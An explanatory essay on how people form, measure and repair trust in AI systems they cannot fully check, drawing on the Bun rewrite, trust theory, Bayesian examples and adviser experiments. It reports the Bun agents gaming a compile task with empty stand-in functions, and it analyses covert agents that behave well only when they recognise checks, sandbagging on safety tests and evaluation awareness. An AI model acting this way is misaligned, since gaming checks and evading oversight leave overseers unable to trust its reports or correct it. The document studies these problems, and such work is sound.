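# How people build, test and repair trust in AI systems they cannot fully verify

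## What it means to trust an AI system that cannot be fully checked

Trust in an AI system is a person's willingness to depend on it, at some risk, because they expect it to behave well. Engineers and psychologists studied trust in autopilots and factory controllers long before chatbots existed, and much of their vocabulary still applies. Large language models, programs that learn to write text and code from very large sets of examples, have broadened the subject because people now give them work they lack the time or skill to check. Researchers want to know how trust forms without such checks, whether it matches the systems' actual quality, and how it changes when users discover that a system has misled them.

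In May 2026, Jarred Sumner had AI agents translate Bun, a program he created that developers use to run JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust. An agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as editing files and running commands, as well as answer questions. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that about 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude worked at once at the peak, and that the agents added just over a million lines of code in eleven days. Claude Code, the tool that ran the agents, at that time asked its user by default to approve commands and file changes, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Sumner's agents reached 1,300 lines a minute, which is too fast for anyone to give such approvals much thought.

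Sumner relied on other checks. Bun already had a test suite with more than a million assertions, written in a third language, so it worked on both the old program and the new one. Two more copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw only the changed code and were told to assume it was wrong. Sumner watched the outputs, read "a lot of the code" beside the original, and confirmed that the tests were being run and not skipped. He merged the new version after every test passed. It had 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did), all of which the team has since fixed. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so this account of a success comes from an interested party.

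### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trustworthiness is whether the system deserves to be depended on. Reliance is what a person does, such as following the system's advice or merging its code, whether or not they say they trust it. Trust, trustworthiness and reliance often rise and fall together, but in the Bun project they did not.

Sumner relied on the system before he trusted it much. He did not expect the translation to work, but tried it because a failed week would be a small loss. His trust rose within days as the tests began to pass. The system's trustworthiness changed separately. At one point the agents, asked to get the code to compile, replaced the functions that would not compile with empty stand-ins. Sumner edited the reviewers' instructions, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours. The system then deserved more trust than it had that morning, and would have even if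 he had kept doubting it. The 19 regressions were already in the code when he felt sure enough to merge it, so finding them later could lower his trust without making the code any worse.

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control it. Cooperation without vulnerability therefore doesn't require trust. A worker may cooperate with a colleague she distrusts because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal, which leaves her with no real risk. Similarly, a programmer who confines an agent to a sealed copy of his files can use it freely while trusting it very little. Predictability is not enough for trust either. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is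 predictable, but his employees are unwilling to make themselves vulnerable by bringing him any.

Mayer and colleagues wrote about people, and limited their definition of trust to a party that seems to act of its own volition. Lee and See applied the idea to machines in *Trust in automation* (2004). They treat trust as an attitude that is shaped by a person's beliefs about a system and influences the intention to use it, which in turn leads to the behaviour of relying on it. Trust therefore guides reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust a controller and still not use it, because switching it on takes longer than doing the job by hand.

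### Grounds for trust, and calibration

Mayer and colleagues reduced a long list of proposed reasons for trusting someone to three. Ability is skill in the relevant domain. It does not transfer to other domains, so a brilliant analyst may be the wrong person to send to an important customer. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is keeping to principles that this person finds acceptable. Each can vary without the others. In their example, a highly skilled would-be mentor with a spotless reputation may feel no attachment to the junior employee, who would then be unwise to confess mistakes to him. A kind mentor who does not know how the company works could also do real damage.

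For machines, Lee and See match ability to performance (what the system does), integrity to process (how it works, and whether that suits the situation) and benevolence to purpose (why its designers built it, and whether the present use fits their intent). These terms avoid ascribing goodwill to an autopilot, and they show where users of AI lack information. Sumner could observe performance by running tests, but he had to infer process and purpose. The empty stand-ins show how that inference can go wrong, because capable agents met the wording of a request but missed its point. Lee and See note that trust with only one basis tends to be fragile, and that understanding motives supports trust better than a record of reliability alone.

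Calibration is the match between how far a person trusts or relies on a system and how trustworthy it is. Lee and See illustrate too much trust with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They illustrate too little trust with paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Trust should not only match trustworthiness on average but also change when capability changes, and it should attach to particular functions rather than to the whole system equally. Most of Bun's regressions came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently, so a well-calibrated reviewer would have accepted most of the translation readily and spent more time on those lines, even though they seemed not to need it.

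All of this assumes that somebody can eventually say what the right answer was. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, challenge that assumption with the example of a hiker who asks an AI tool which of two paths to take as a storm approaches. The tool correctly names the shorter one, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures his head. His trust was well calibrated to the tool's accuracy about distance, but that tells us almost nothing about whether he decided well. They add that an AI system may change what its user wants, and with it the standard for judging the advice. They object to calibration as a general-purpose goal but accept it for well-defined problems. Bun was close to such a problem because the old program defined what the new one should do, whereas advice about a career or a lawsuit usually has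 no such reference.

### Why full checking fails

One obstacle to checking a language model is that none of its parameters can be read as a reason for its output. Parameters are the vast set of numbers the model uses to compute that output, and training adjusts them until the outputs score well. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, contrast this opacity with older machinery, where an operator could look at a misaligned arm and see what had gone wrong. Asking the model to explain itself does not solve the problem, because the explanation is another output that needs checking. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which explanations made people rely on AI more without improving their decisions, and others in which citations raised trust even when they only weakly supported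 the claim.

Time and skill also limit checking. Reading the new Bun at one line every two seconds, forty hours a week, would take fourteen weeks, and understanding it would take much longer. A patient who uses a skin-cancer app lacks the training to confirm its answer, however much time they have. Sumner had AI check the AI's work, which helped to a degree. The reviewers caught memory faults in code that compiled cleanly and looked plausible. But people must then trust the reviewers, and copies of one model may well miss the same faults.

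Finally, tests sample a system's behaviour only under the conditions of the test. One of Bun's regressions never appeared in the debug builds that developers use while working, but broke a feature in the release builds that go out to users. AI models can also behave differently when conditions change. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) used a skin-lesion classifier whose predictions could change greatly when a photograph of the same lesion was slightly rotated, blurred or brightened. They also cite pooled evidence that such classifiers match or beat non-expert clinicians on curated test images, but that their performance varies substantially from one setting to another. A language model may also recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave differently as a result.

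### Error and covert behaviour

Covert behaviour is an action, aim or capacity that an AI system or its design conceals from the people relying on it. An error is a wrong result that involves no concealment, such as the fault that surfaced only in Bun's release builds. The empty stand-in functions were closer to covert behaviour. The agents had begun to leave long comments in the code to justify their workarounds, so a reader could see what they had done. The same shortcut would have been covert if they had reported those functions as finished.

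The two differ in whether something is concealed, regardless of the size of the harm or any view about machine intentions. If a company instructs a model to mislead customers, the resulting behaviour is covert even if the model has no aims. The difference is hard for users to see. In the experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models made false claims because the researchers had instructed them to, and could answer the same questions correctly without those instructions. Even participants who had learned to adjust their reliance were unsure whether the cause was malicious instruction or an honest mistake.

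An error is mainly evidence about an AI system's ability, and a user who sees enough errors can estimate how often to expect them. Concealment is evidence about the system's integrity and benevolence. It also makes the record behind the user's estimate less reliable, because some of the earlier good results may only have looked good.

### How researchers measure trust

Researchers most often measure trust with questionnaires, some about a system as a whole and others repeated after every case. In a study by Freel and colleagues, 364 people playing military operators or social-media moderators watched a classifier label 14 images, with at most one mistake, and then rated their trust on a five-point scale. The participants had nothing to lose if a label was wrong. Freel and colleagues distinguish trust from confidence by whether the person has something to lose, so by their standard, ratings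 like these may be closer to confidence.

Respondents may also not draw the same distinctions as researchers. Ventura and colleagues asked 418 people in the UK to judge 15 skin-lesion predictions each, separately rating their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. Participants had difficulty telling the three apart. The study is useful because it compared these ratings with the classifier's actual performance on the cases each person saw, which a trust score alone does not measure.

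Other measures are behavioural. Researchers count how often people follow advice, or how often they approve an action without checking it when they could have. They may also tie money to the outcome, so that participants lose some by choosing badly. Each of these measures captures more than trust. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the tool's permission prompts. This is the vendor's own figure, published in support of a product change, and an approval may reflect trust, fatigue or a plainly harmless command.

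People's ratings of an AI system can differ sharply from how they act. Participants in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* rated an unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but followed its advice on 61% of the final trials, even though they had received feedback on its answers. University students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) called AI "terrible at math" and used it anyway, one of them because there was nobody else to ask at two in the morning. Mayer and colleagues had already listed a lack of alternatives as one reason people cooperate without trust. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that people preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed what they did when payment depended on it.

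Even the direction of the relationship between trust and reliance can depend on how the data are grouped. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, found that people who trusted the system more agreed with it more often (a correlation of 0.425). Within each of the three explanation conditions, however, the reported correlation was negative, between −0.17 and −0.35, though the weakest was not statistically significant. Both results can hold if the conditions that raised average trust also raised average agreement, but then the overall correlation is little evidence of whether a more trusting individual relies more on the system.

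*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes trust as a broad impression of a system and reliance as a series of case-by-case choices, and recommends measuring them separately. But Benk and Sokol point out that researchers often measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance by counting how many times a person follows the AI. A study designed this way cannot show when the two diverge.

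### What each kind of evidence can show

Laboratory experiments can establish causes because researchers randomly assign people to systems, but the stakes are low and participants use the systems only briefly. Records of deployed use capture real work, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* observes that a conversation log preserves what users say next and mostly omits their private beliefs and later decisions. Surveys can measure those beliefs, including in large populations if the sample is good, but they rely on people's own reports of what they do.

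A case report such as Sumner's proves that something can happen and often shows how. It does not show how often it happens, and people are more likely to write up successes and scandals than ordinary weeks. Technical tests examine the AI system, not its users, so they provide evidence only about whether the system is trustworthy. Researchers can use theory to estimate how much a system's good results should raise a person's trust, given assumptions about what that person believed beforehand and how likely a deceptive system would be to produce the same results as an honest one.

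## What theory says trust should do as evidence comes in

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how far a new observation should change a belief, and it is easiest to use with odds. A person starts with some odds that a system is sound, meaning that it conceals nothing that matters to them, rather than covert. After each observation, they multiply those odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the chance that a sound system would produce that observation divided by the chance that a covert one would. If both are equally likely to produce it, the ratio is 1 and the odds should stay the same, however reassuring or alarming the observation seems.

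### A hundred clean checks, then a suspicious one

Imagine a company that starts using an AI agent and puts the odds that it is sound at 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. Staff regularly check a piece of the agent's work. A sound agent looks suspicious by accident in 0.1% of checks. A covert agent looks suspicious in 1%, because it misbehaves only occasionally and hides some of what it does. (The figures are only illustrative.)

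One clean check has a likelihood ratio of 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, so it changes hardly anything. A hundred of them together multiply the odds by about 2.5:

9 × (0.999/0.99)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 22.2

Odds of 22.2 to 1 are a probability of about 96%. That is a modest gain for a hundred checks, because covert agents often produce no suspicious results either. A sound agent would get through 100 checks without a suspicious result about 90% of the time, and a covert agent about 37% of the time.

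Suppose the next check turns up something suspicious, such as a log entry that does not match what the agent reported. The ratio for this result is 0.001/0.01, or one tenth. The odds drop to 2.2 to 1 and the probability to about 69%, well below where the company began. Each clean check still multiplies the odds by only 1.009, so the company needs about 255 of them to return to 96%.

Here, arithmetic alone makes trust grow slowly and collapse quickly, so the pattern need not be a human failing. The same arithmetic limits the collapse. After the finding, the agent is still more likely to be sound (69%) than covert, so a manager who takes the finding as proof of deceit has overreacted.

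### When the assumptions fail

The starting odds are a judgement, and people can reasonably differ about them. A sceptic who began at even odds would be at 71% after the hundred clean checks and 20% after the suspicious one. An optimist who began at 99 to 1 would be at 99.6% and then 96%. Both multiplied their odds by the same ratios, but they may still disagree about whether to keep the agent.

The result also depends on the error rates. If sound agents look suspicious in 0.5% of checks, the hundred clean checks bring the company's confidence in the agent to 94%, and the suspicious one lowers it only to 88%. The company can estimate how often sound software sets off false alarms, but it will find it much harder to estimate how often a covert agent would give itself away unless it has confirmed cases to learn from.

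Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the checks are independent. If the staff have really run ten different tests ten times each, and the repeats always give the same result, they have only ten checks' worth of evidence and should be at 91%.

Finally, earlier evidence counts in full only if the agent has stayed the same. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) describe a scheduling task in which a software change alters a partner's performance on only one kind of job. How much earlier results on that kind of job still count depends on how much the partner's performance changed, and results from other kinds of job are no evidence about performance on that one. Chu and Huang also point out that a partner's success under guidance is limited evidence that it can work alone.

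The example fails most badly if a covert agent can tell when staff are checking it. Suppose it recognises some of the checks and looks exactly like a sound agent in those. Its rate of suspicious results then falls towards the sound agent's 0.1%, so both clean and suspicious results become weaker evidence of which kind of agent it is.

| Share of checks a covert agent recognises | Probability of soundness after 100 clean checks | Probability after one suspicious result as well | Further clean checks needed to undo that result |
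|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 69% | 255 |
| Half | 93% | 72% | 378 |
| Nine in ten | 91% | 84% | 713 |
| All | 90% | 90% | Nothing to undo |

If the covert agent recognises every check, a million clean results would leave the company's odds at 9 to 1. A suspicious result would not lower its trust either, but only because a sound agent would be as likely to produce one as a covert agent. Recognising a check need not involve any intention. The odds would be the same if the agent's training had happened to link the look of a test with careful behaviour.

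A company will rarely know how much a covert agent would recognise. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that such an agent would recognise every check and a 50% chance that it would recognise none. A hundred clean checks then bring the probability of soundness to 93%. More clean checks can raise it towards 94.7% but never past it, because they gradually rule out a covert agent that cannot recognise checks but provide no evidence against one that recognises them all. To reach 96%, the company would need a different kind of check.

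### When another check is worth its cost

Whether the company should use the agent depends on the stakes as well as the probability that the agent is sound. If the company gains one unit from using a sound agent and loses five from using a covert one, it should use the agent only while the odds of soundness are better than 5 to 1. It would rely on the agent at 22.2 to 1 and stop at 2.2 to 1. If it would lose only one unit from using a covert agent, it should keep using the agent at both odds. The suspicious finding lowers trust by the same amount whatever the stakes, but it changes reliance only when they are high.

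The stakes also determine whether another check is worth running. When the stakes are low, a company at odds of 22.2 to 1 would keep using the agent whatever the result of the next check, so that check alone has no value for the decision. A longer series of checks might be useful, since two suspicious results would bring the odds below even.

Chu and Huang tested whether language models reason this way when they themselves rely on a partner. They wrote 324 scenarios in which a model makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate, check, help or take over, and they calculated the best choice at each step. In 74 of the scenarios, the model could pay to test a collaborator before deciding whether to replace it, and in 32 of those the best choice was not to test. Claude Sonnet 5 paid for a test in 29 of the 32, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. In one scenario, six of the seven models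 paid 0.30 for a trial that reduced expected later losses by only 0.046. GPT-5.6 Sol declined the trial. It made the best choice at all three steps in 314 of the 324 scenarios.

Some models responded to evidence in the right direction but bought too much protection. After a partner succeeded, the ordinary contract was the cheapest option, but Gemini and Sonnet chose a more protective one. After a failure, they chose an even more protective one. Chu and Huang gave the models the probabilities and costs, so the results show how models use such numbers. Real users have to guess them, which is usually harder than using them.

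### Honesty and competence

The company's checks were about concealment, where one bad result outweighs many good ones. For skill, a good result often counts for more than a bad one. The psychologists Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer proposed in 1979 that people have different expectations about honesty and skill. People expect an honest person to act honestly nearly all the time, but they also expect a dishonest person to act honestly when it suits them, so a dishonest act is much stronger evidence of character than an honest one. With skill, they expect a strong chess player to lose sometimes but do not expect a beginner to win a tournament, so one great success can be more informative than one failure.

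Reeder and Brewer were describing how people reason. Whether that reasoning is right depends on how often capable and incapable agents succeed at the task. Suppose a capable agent completes a hard programming task 60% of the time and an incapable one 2% of the time. A success multiplies the odds that the agent is capable by 30, and a failure multiplies them by about 0.41, so it takes four failures to cancel one success. On an easy task, a failure can be stronger evidence than a success. If capable agents complete the task 99.9% of the time and incapable ones 90%, incapable agents are 100 times as likely to fail, while a success barely changes the odds.

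AI systems may fit these expectations about skill less well than people do. Anyone who can win a chess tournament can also set up the board. But the agents that translated Bun produced a million lines of mostly working code and still made mistakes on lines that looked the same in both languages and behaved differently. An AI system's success on a hard task is good evidence about similar tasks, but weaker evidence about tasks that a person would find easier.

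The rule about honesty has limits. *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly* reports the opposite asymmetry for moderate moral behaviour. People expect a fair person to act unfairly at times, so a small lapse counts against them less than a serious one.

The difference between honesty and competence also matters when people try to win trust back. A lie casts doubt on earlier successes too, so developers have a strong incentive to describe concealed behaviour as a bug. *Removing the shadow of suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) compared apologies with denials in two studies of accused people. Apologies repaired trust better when the accusation concerned competence, and denials worked better when it concerned integrity. Co-author Kurt Dirks explains in a Washington University news release of the same title that people give a breach of integrity more weight than any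 later show of repentance.

### Trust, or only reliance?

The company's calculation doesn't depend on whether the agent has motives. The company could reason the same way about a smoke detector. Some philosophers would conclude that the company is deciding whether to rely on the agent, not whether to trust it.

Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), distinguishes trust from reliance by good will. Customers may have no choice but to keep buying from the local shop even after someone has poisoned food on its shelves. They can rely on the shopkeeper's wish for profit to make him take precautions, and on security guards to frighten off poisoners. They trust the shopkeeper only if they also count on him to want his customers unharmed. In Baier's first account, to trust is to accept being vulnerable to another person's ill will, which is possible but not expected. People also react differently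 when trust fails than when reliance does. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, might have been disappointed if he had slept in one day, but he would not have betrayed them.

Baier adds that people usually trust someone with something specific, and leave them some discretion in looking after it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has taken on more than the parents entrusted to him, and is untrustworthy in doing so, even if he means well. If a programmer asks an agent to fix one function and it reorganises the whole project, the programmer has a similar complaint, even if the new code is good.

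*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that AI is not something people can trust. People can have confidence in an AI system, believe it is competent and be vulnerable to what it does. But trust also requires that the other party could betray them, and that they expect it to act out of good will or a commitment to do what it should. An AI system is not moved by knowing that someone is counting on it, and it cannot bear moral responsibility for letting them down. When it fails, it makes sense to feel disappointed rather than betrayed, as with a broken lift.

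Ryan, like Mayer and colleagues, holds that trust requires more than predicting that the other party will perform. If prediction were enough, AI would qualify as something people can trust. But women can, for example, rely on a sexist employer who behaves well only because he fears legal sanctions, without trusting him. People may also trust when they have little reason to predict that the other party will perform, as when they make peace with a party that has broken its word before.

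Ryan also worries that calling AI trustworthy lets its makers avoid responsibility. If a fault in a self-driving car's software causes a crash, the manufacturer should not be able to blame the car's autonomy. Similarly, eBay's users rely on its algorithms but trust the company and the people who work there. Ryan was writing about narrow AI, systems built for limited tasks. Today's agents are far more general, but the argument depends on AI lacking feelings and moral responsibility, and a wider range of skills does not provide either.

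Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) argue in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* that trust in AI makes sense even if current systems have no motives, good will or moral obligations, because it can be a separate notion from trust between people. Both kinds of trust require reliability and something more, and both matter because the person who trusts is at risk. Between people, the extra element is usually good will or obligation. For AI, they propose qualities such as fairness, transparency and respect for users' autonomy. One of their examples is software that detects skin cancer. Some versions are opaque and do much worse on dark skin, and a hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would miss both problems.

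In this reply, Zanotti and colleagues keep the word "trust" but concede much of Ryan's case, since a fair and transparent program still cannot betray anyone in Baier's sense. A critic could also demand fairness and transparency without mentioning trust. But they are right that a success rate leaves out things users need to know, and anyone who prefers to speak of "reliable AI" will have to account for those things too.

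They also discuss the view that people trust an AI system once they stop monitoring it. A doctor at first relies on a diagnostic program while tracking its mistakes, and comes to trust it when she uses it without gathering more information about how well it works. The company in the example would begin to trust when it reached 96% and stopped checking. This view doesn't require good will, and it identifies a moment that matters in practice, because a covert agent is much less likely to be exposed once monitoring stops.

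Much of this dispute is about which meaning of a word to prefer. It matters more to users whose motives they depend on. Lee and See had already traced a machine's purpose to its designers, who can bear ill will, break promises and deserve blame.

### Three kinds of deception, and when one is a betrayal

In *Robot Betrayal* (2020), Danaher discusses robots that deceive and asks whose motives a robot's signals really serve. He names this question after Cyrano de Bergerac, who writes another man's love letters in Edmond Rostand's play. Danaher says a robot deceives when it uses a signal in a way that violates the expectations people normally attach to it and serves an ulterior end. That end may be the manufacturer's, so the robot does not need intentions of its own.

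Danaher sorts these deceptions by what the signal is about. External state deception concerns the world outside the robot, as when a medical robot misleads a patient about her health to tempt her into unnecessary treatment. In superficial state deception, the robot appears to have a capacity or inner state that it lacks, such as when it seems to look at someone but cannot see. In hidden state deception, the robot conceals a capacity or state that it has, such as when it turns its eyes away from a person while a concealed camera keeps recording.

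Covert behaviour overlaps with these categories but does not match any one of them. A model that scores below its real ability on a safety test conceals a capacity, which is hidden state deception. An agent that reports an empty function as finished is also behaving covertly, but its false statement is about code, which makes it external state deception.

Danaher argues that superficial state deception is usually not deception. He reasons that nobody can observe another person's feelings directly, so behaviour is the best evidence anyone has of them, and it would be arbitrary to demand more of a robot. If a robot consistently behaves as though it cares for someone, that person is justified in treating the care as genuine. This view, which he calls ethical behaviourism, is a claim about evidence and leaves open what robots are like inside. The evidence also has to be complete and consistent.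 Painted eyes do not show that a robot can see, and a robot that is sometimes affectionate but at other times acts against its user's interests may be a false friend.

Danaher regards hidden state deception as the most worrying kind because it can amount to betrayal. He draws on the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who distinguishes thin relations, such as a market exchange, from thick ones, such as friendship. Thick relations rest on shared history and belonging and carry duties of loyalty, so betrayal gives a person good reason to re-evaluate what the relation meant. Danaher argues that people can have thick relations with companion and care robots, partly because companies design and market them for that role. If a companion robot secretly records its owner for an advertiser, the company has encouraged an attachment and then exploited it.

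Hidden state deception is therefore a betrayal only where the relation is thick, and a customer's relation to a robot that makes coffee is not. External state deception can also be a betrayal, for example if a companion constantly gives its owner bad advice. By this standard, most covert behaviour by a coding agent is not betrayal, since a programmer's relation to a licensed tool is thin. Danaher mentions another source of loyalty that suits this case better. Lawyers owe fiduciary duties to their clients, and the law could place similar duties on those who control an AI system, even where the user's relation to it is thin. His ranking of the three kinds of deception is an ethical argument, and researchers have since asked people to rate examples of each.

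Other writers are much less tolerant of superficial states. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, argue that a robot can deceive people without anyone intending it, because its looks and behaviour can lead them to overestimate what it can do. They consider this wrong when it harms individuals or society. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, treat a machine's claim to have emotions or an enduring self as explicit deception, because they hold that current machines cannot have either. They would permit such claims only in rare cases where they are absolutely necessary, such as talking someone out of suicide.

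Danaher could answer that Babel and colleagues assume what they need to prove, since he doubts that anyone has better evidence of inner states than behaviour. The objection about harm is harder for him to answer. He accepts that people can jump to conclusions from too few cues, but a convincing assistant gives them good reason to do so. Someone who overestimates it may then trust it with decisions it makes badly.

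An agent that behaves well only when it recognises that it is being checked poses a further problem for ethical behaviourism. Danaher advises looking for inconsistency, but this agent's users see only its good behaviour, so they would be justified in believing it sound even though it is not. His test works only if users can also observe the agent when nothing in the situation suggests that it is being checked.

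Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, doubt that telling users what a system can do is a sufficient remedy. A robot can close its eyes and keep watching through another camera, and people who know about the camera may still respond to the closed eyes as they would to a person's, because social instincts are hard to override. Their argument is about physical robots, which often provoke stronger reactions than characters on a screen, so it may apply less strongly to chatbots.

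### What repair has to change

After a trust violation, a developer can try verbal repair, such as apologies, explanations, denials and promises, or structural repair, which changes what the system can do or who can check it. By the rule about odds, either kind should raise trust only if it makes it more likely that the system is sound.

If the agent in the example apologises for the mismatched log entry, the company should usually stay at 69%, because a covert agent could apologise just as readily as a sound one. A promise from the developer can count for more if breaking it would hurt the developer, because a developer who expected to break it would then be less likely to make it. An explanation counts if someone can verify it. If the staff trace the mismatch to a clock error that would have affected any agent, the company can disregard it and return to 96% without any new checks.

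People do not always follow this standard. In the studies by Kim and colleagues, denial repaired trust better than apology after a breach of integrity, plausibly because an apology confirms the fact that counts most against the accused. But a guilty person has at least as much reason to deny as an innocent one, so a denial may win back trust that the speaker does not deserve. Rhodes, Clarke and Yamaguchi (2025) cite research in which apologies seemed more sincere when they mentioned changes in procedure. It is reasonable to listen for such changes, but mentioning them is only verbal repair until somebody confirms them. Experimenters have since tested apologies by AI systems too.

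The most direct structural repair changes the agent's likely behaviour. Suppose the developer retrains the agent, and the company believes that retraining has an 80% chance of making a covert agent sound and would leave a sound one unchanged. The probability that the agent is sound then rises from 69% to 94%, as much as it would after about 210 clean checks. The company needs a good reason to believe the 80% figure, such as outside tests of the same method on agents that really were covert. Retraining on the failed checks could also mainly teach the agent to recognise them, so that its record improves while its behaviour elsewhere stays the same.

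Another option is to make checks harder for the agent to recognise. If a covert agent would recognise nine checks in ten, the company needs about 1,000 clean checks to raise its trust from 90% to 96%. If it would recognise only half, about 200 are enough. The developer could draw the checks from real work, or let outsiders inspect finished work that the agent had no reason to expect anyone to examine. Ground-truth feedback, such as learning months later whether a forecast came true, can serve the same purpose. Better checks do not make the agent more trustworthy, and if it is covert, they should lower the company's trust.

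The company can also limit the damage the agent could do. If it takes away access to customer records and payments, a covert agent might do two units of damage instead of five. The company then needs odds of only 2 to 1 to justify using the agent, so the 2.2 to 1 left after the suspicious finding is enough, even though restricting access hasn't made the company trust the agent any more.

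## Experiments on how people come to trust an AI adviser

The company in the worked example saw the result of every check, but people who ask an AI system for advice often never learn whether it was right. They have to judge it by how convincing it seems. For *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Cameron Jones and colleagues ran four experiments to test how well people do this. They varied how often an adviser was right and whether people found out.

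### Five conversations with an adviser

Participants first answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two options, and rated their confidence in each answer. For example, they had to say whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone in a canoe moves a rock from the boat into the pool (it falls). The questions were hard to answer by intuition, and students in the first experiment got 49% right, about the same as guessing.

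Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's model GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. They varied its track record over the first four conversations by having it argue for the right answer in all four, two or none. It agreed with the participant's own answer in two of the four and disagreed in the other two. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed. The main result is the share of people who then switched to the adviser's answer, which measures reliance rather than trust.

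In some experiments, participants saw the correct answer after each conversation (ground-truth feedback). The last question was sometimes one they had felt unsure about and sometimes one they had felt confident about. The fourth experiment, with 386 adults recruited online, used the newer GPT-5 and had some participants advise others.

| Experiment | Last question | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
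|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, conversations (106 students) | Sure, and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, conversations (97 students) | Sure, and correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser (140 adults) | Sure, correct or not | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser (123 adults) | Sure, correct or not | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

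Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference. Students in the second experiment followed an adviser that had been wrong all four times as readily as one that had never been wrong. In the third experiment, people followed the adviser that had never been right slightly more often (48% versus 38%), but chance could easily produce that gap between groups of about 50 people. The third experiment also randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, which rules out the possibility that the first two experiments differed only because they had recruited different kinds of student.

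When people received feedback, the adviser's record affected how much they relied on it, but less than it could have. In the first experiment, 61% followed the never-right adviser after seeing all four of its previous answers marked wrong. About 40% would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were. Reliance on this adviser dropped to a level the researchers could not distinguish from chance (21%) only when people were confident of their own answer.

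In the third experiment, the 67% were people who abandoned a correct answer when a previously perfect adviser argued for a wrong one. The researchers had picked the question that each person had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. Feedback protected people from the bad adviser but made them more likely to accept a lie from the good one, since only 38% gave way when they had not seen its record confirmed.

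Those people acted reasonably. The adviser had been right four times out of four, while two of their own four confident answers had been wrong. Someone who starts with no idea of an adviser's accuracy, and treats every level as equally likely, should estimate it at five in six after four successes. If their own confident answers are right only half the time, the adviser's answer is the better bet. But they could not tell from four honest answers that the fifth would be a lie. The company faced the same difficulty with an agent that behaves well when it recognises a check.

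People without feedback noticed some falsehoods. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 81% of the time if it was true and 48% if it was false. Yet those who had resisted false claims relied on the adviser just as much in the last conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that they were sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. In the second experiment, students also rated the always-right adviser as wrong less often than the other advisers, so they had noticed some difference in quality, but it did not affect how they acted.

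### Human advisers, and where reliance starts

In the fourth experiment, where everyone received feedback, people's final answers matched the AI adviser's 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65%. Both averages cover all five conversations, including ones where the adviser supported what the person already thought, so they overstate how often people changed their minds. A cleaner comparison is the first disagreement, before either adviser had a track record, when the AI persuaded people 83% of the time and the humans 50%.

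The human advisers were other participants with no special knowledge. They argued against their own original answer in about half of the conversations, and their messages were a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when defending a correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, against 5% for the AI. One said that helium lets a balloon "defy gravity". The 83% and 65% therefore come from comparing a fluent, well-informed adviser with an untrained stranger. They are also poor evidence that people prefer AI as such, because the researchers did not tell participants which kind of adviser they had. Of the people who had talked to the AI, 94% recognised it, but those who had talked to a person could only guess.

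A good record helped the AI much more than it helped the human advisers. On the last question, people followed the always-right AI far more often than the half-right one (90% against 55%), while the difference between the always-right and half-right humans was small enough to be due to chance. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may expect a machine to be consistent, and so treat its past as a better guide to its future. Alternatively, they suggest, the human advisers may have lost the benefit of their good record by explaining correct answers badly.

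The researchers found little sign of the pattern they had expected, in which people start out wary and rely on the AI more as it proves itself. In the fourth experiment, reliance on the always-right AI did not rise significantly (it was 83% at the first disagreement and 90% at the last), and reliance on the half-right AI fell. The researchers conclude that people start with high trust in language models and lose it when they see evidence of error.

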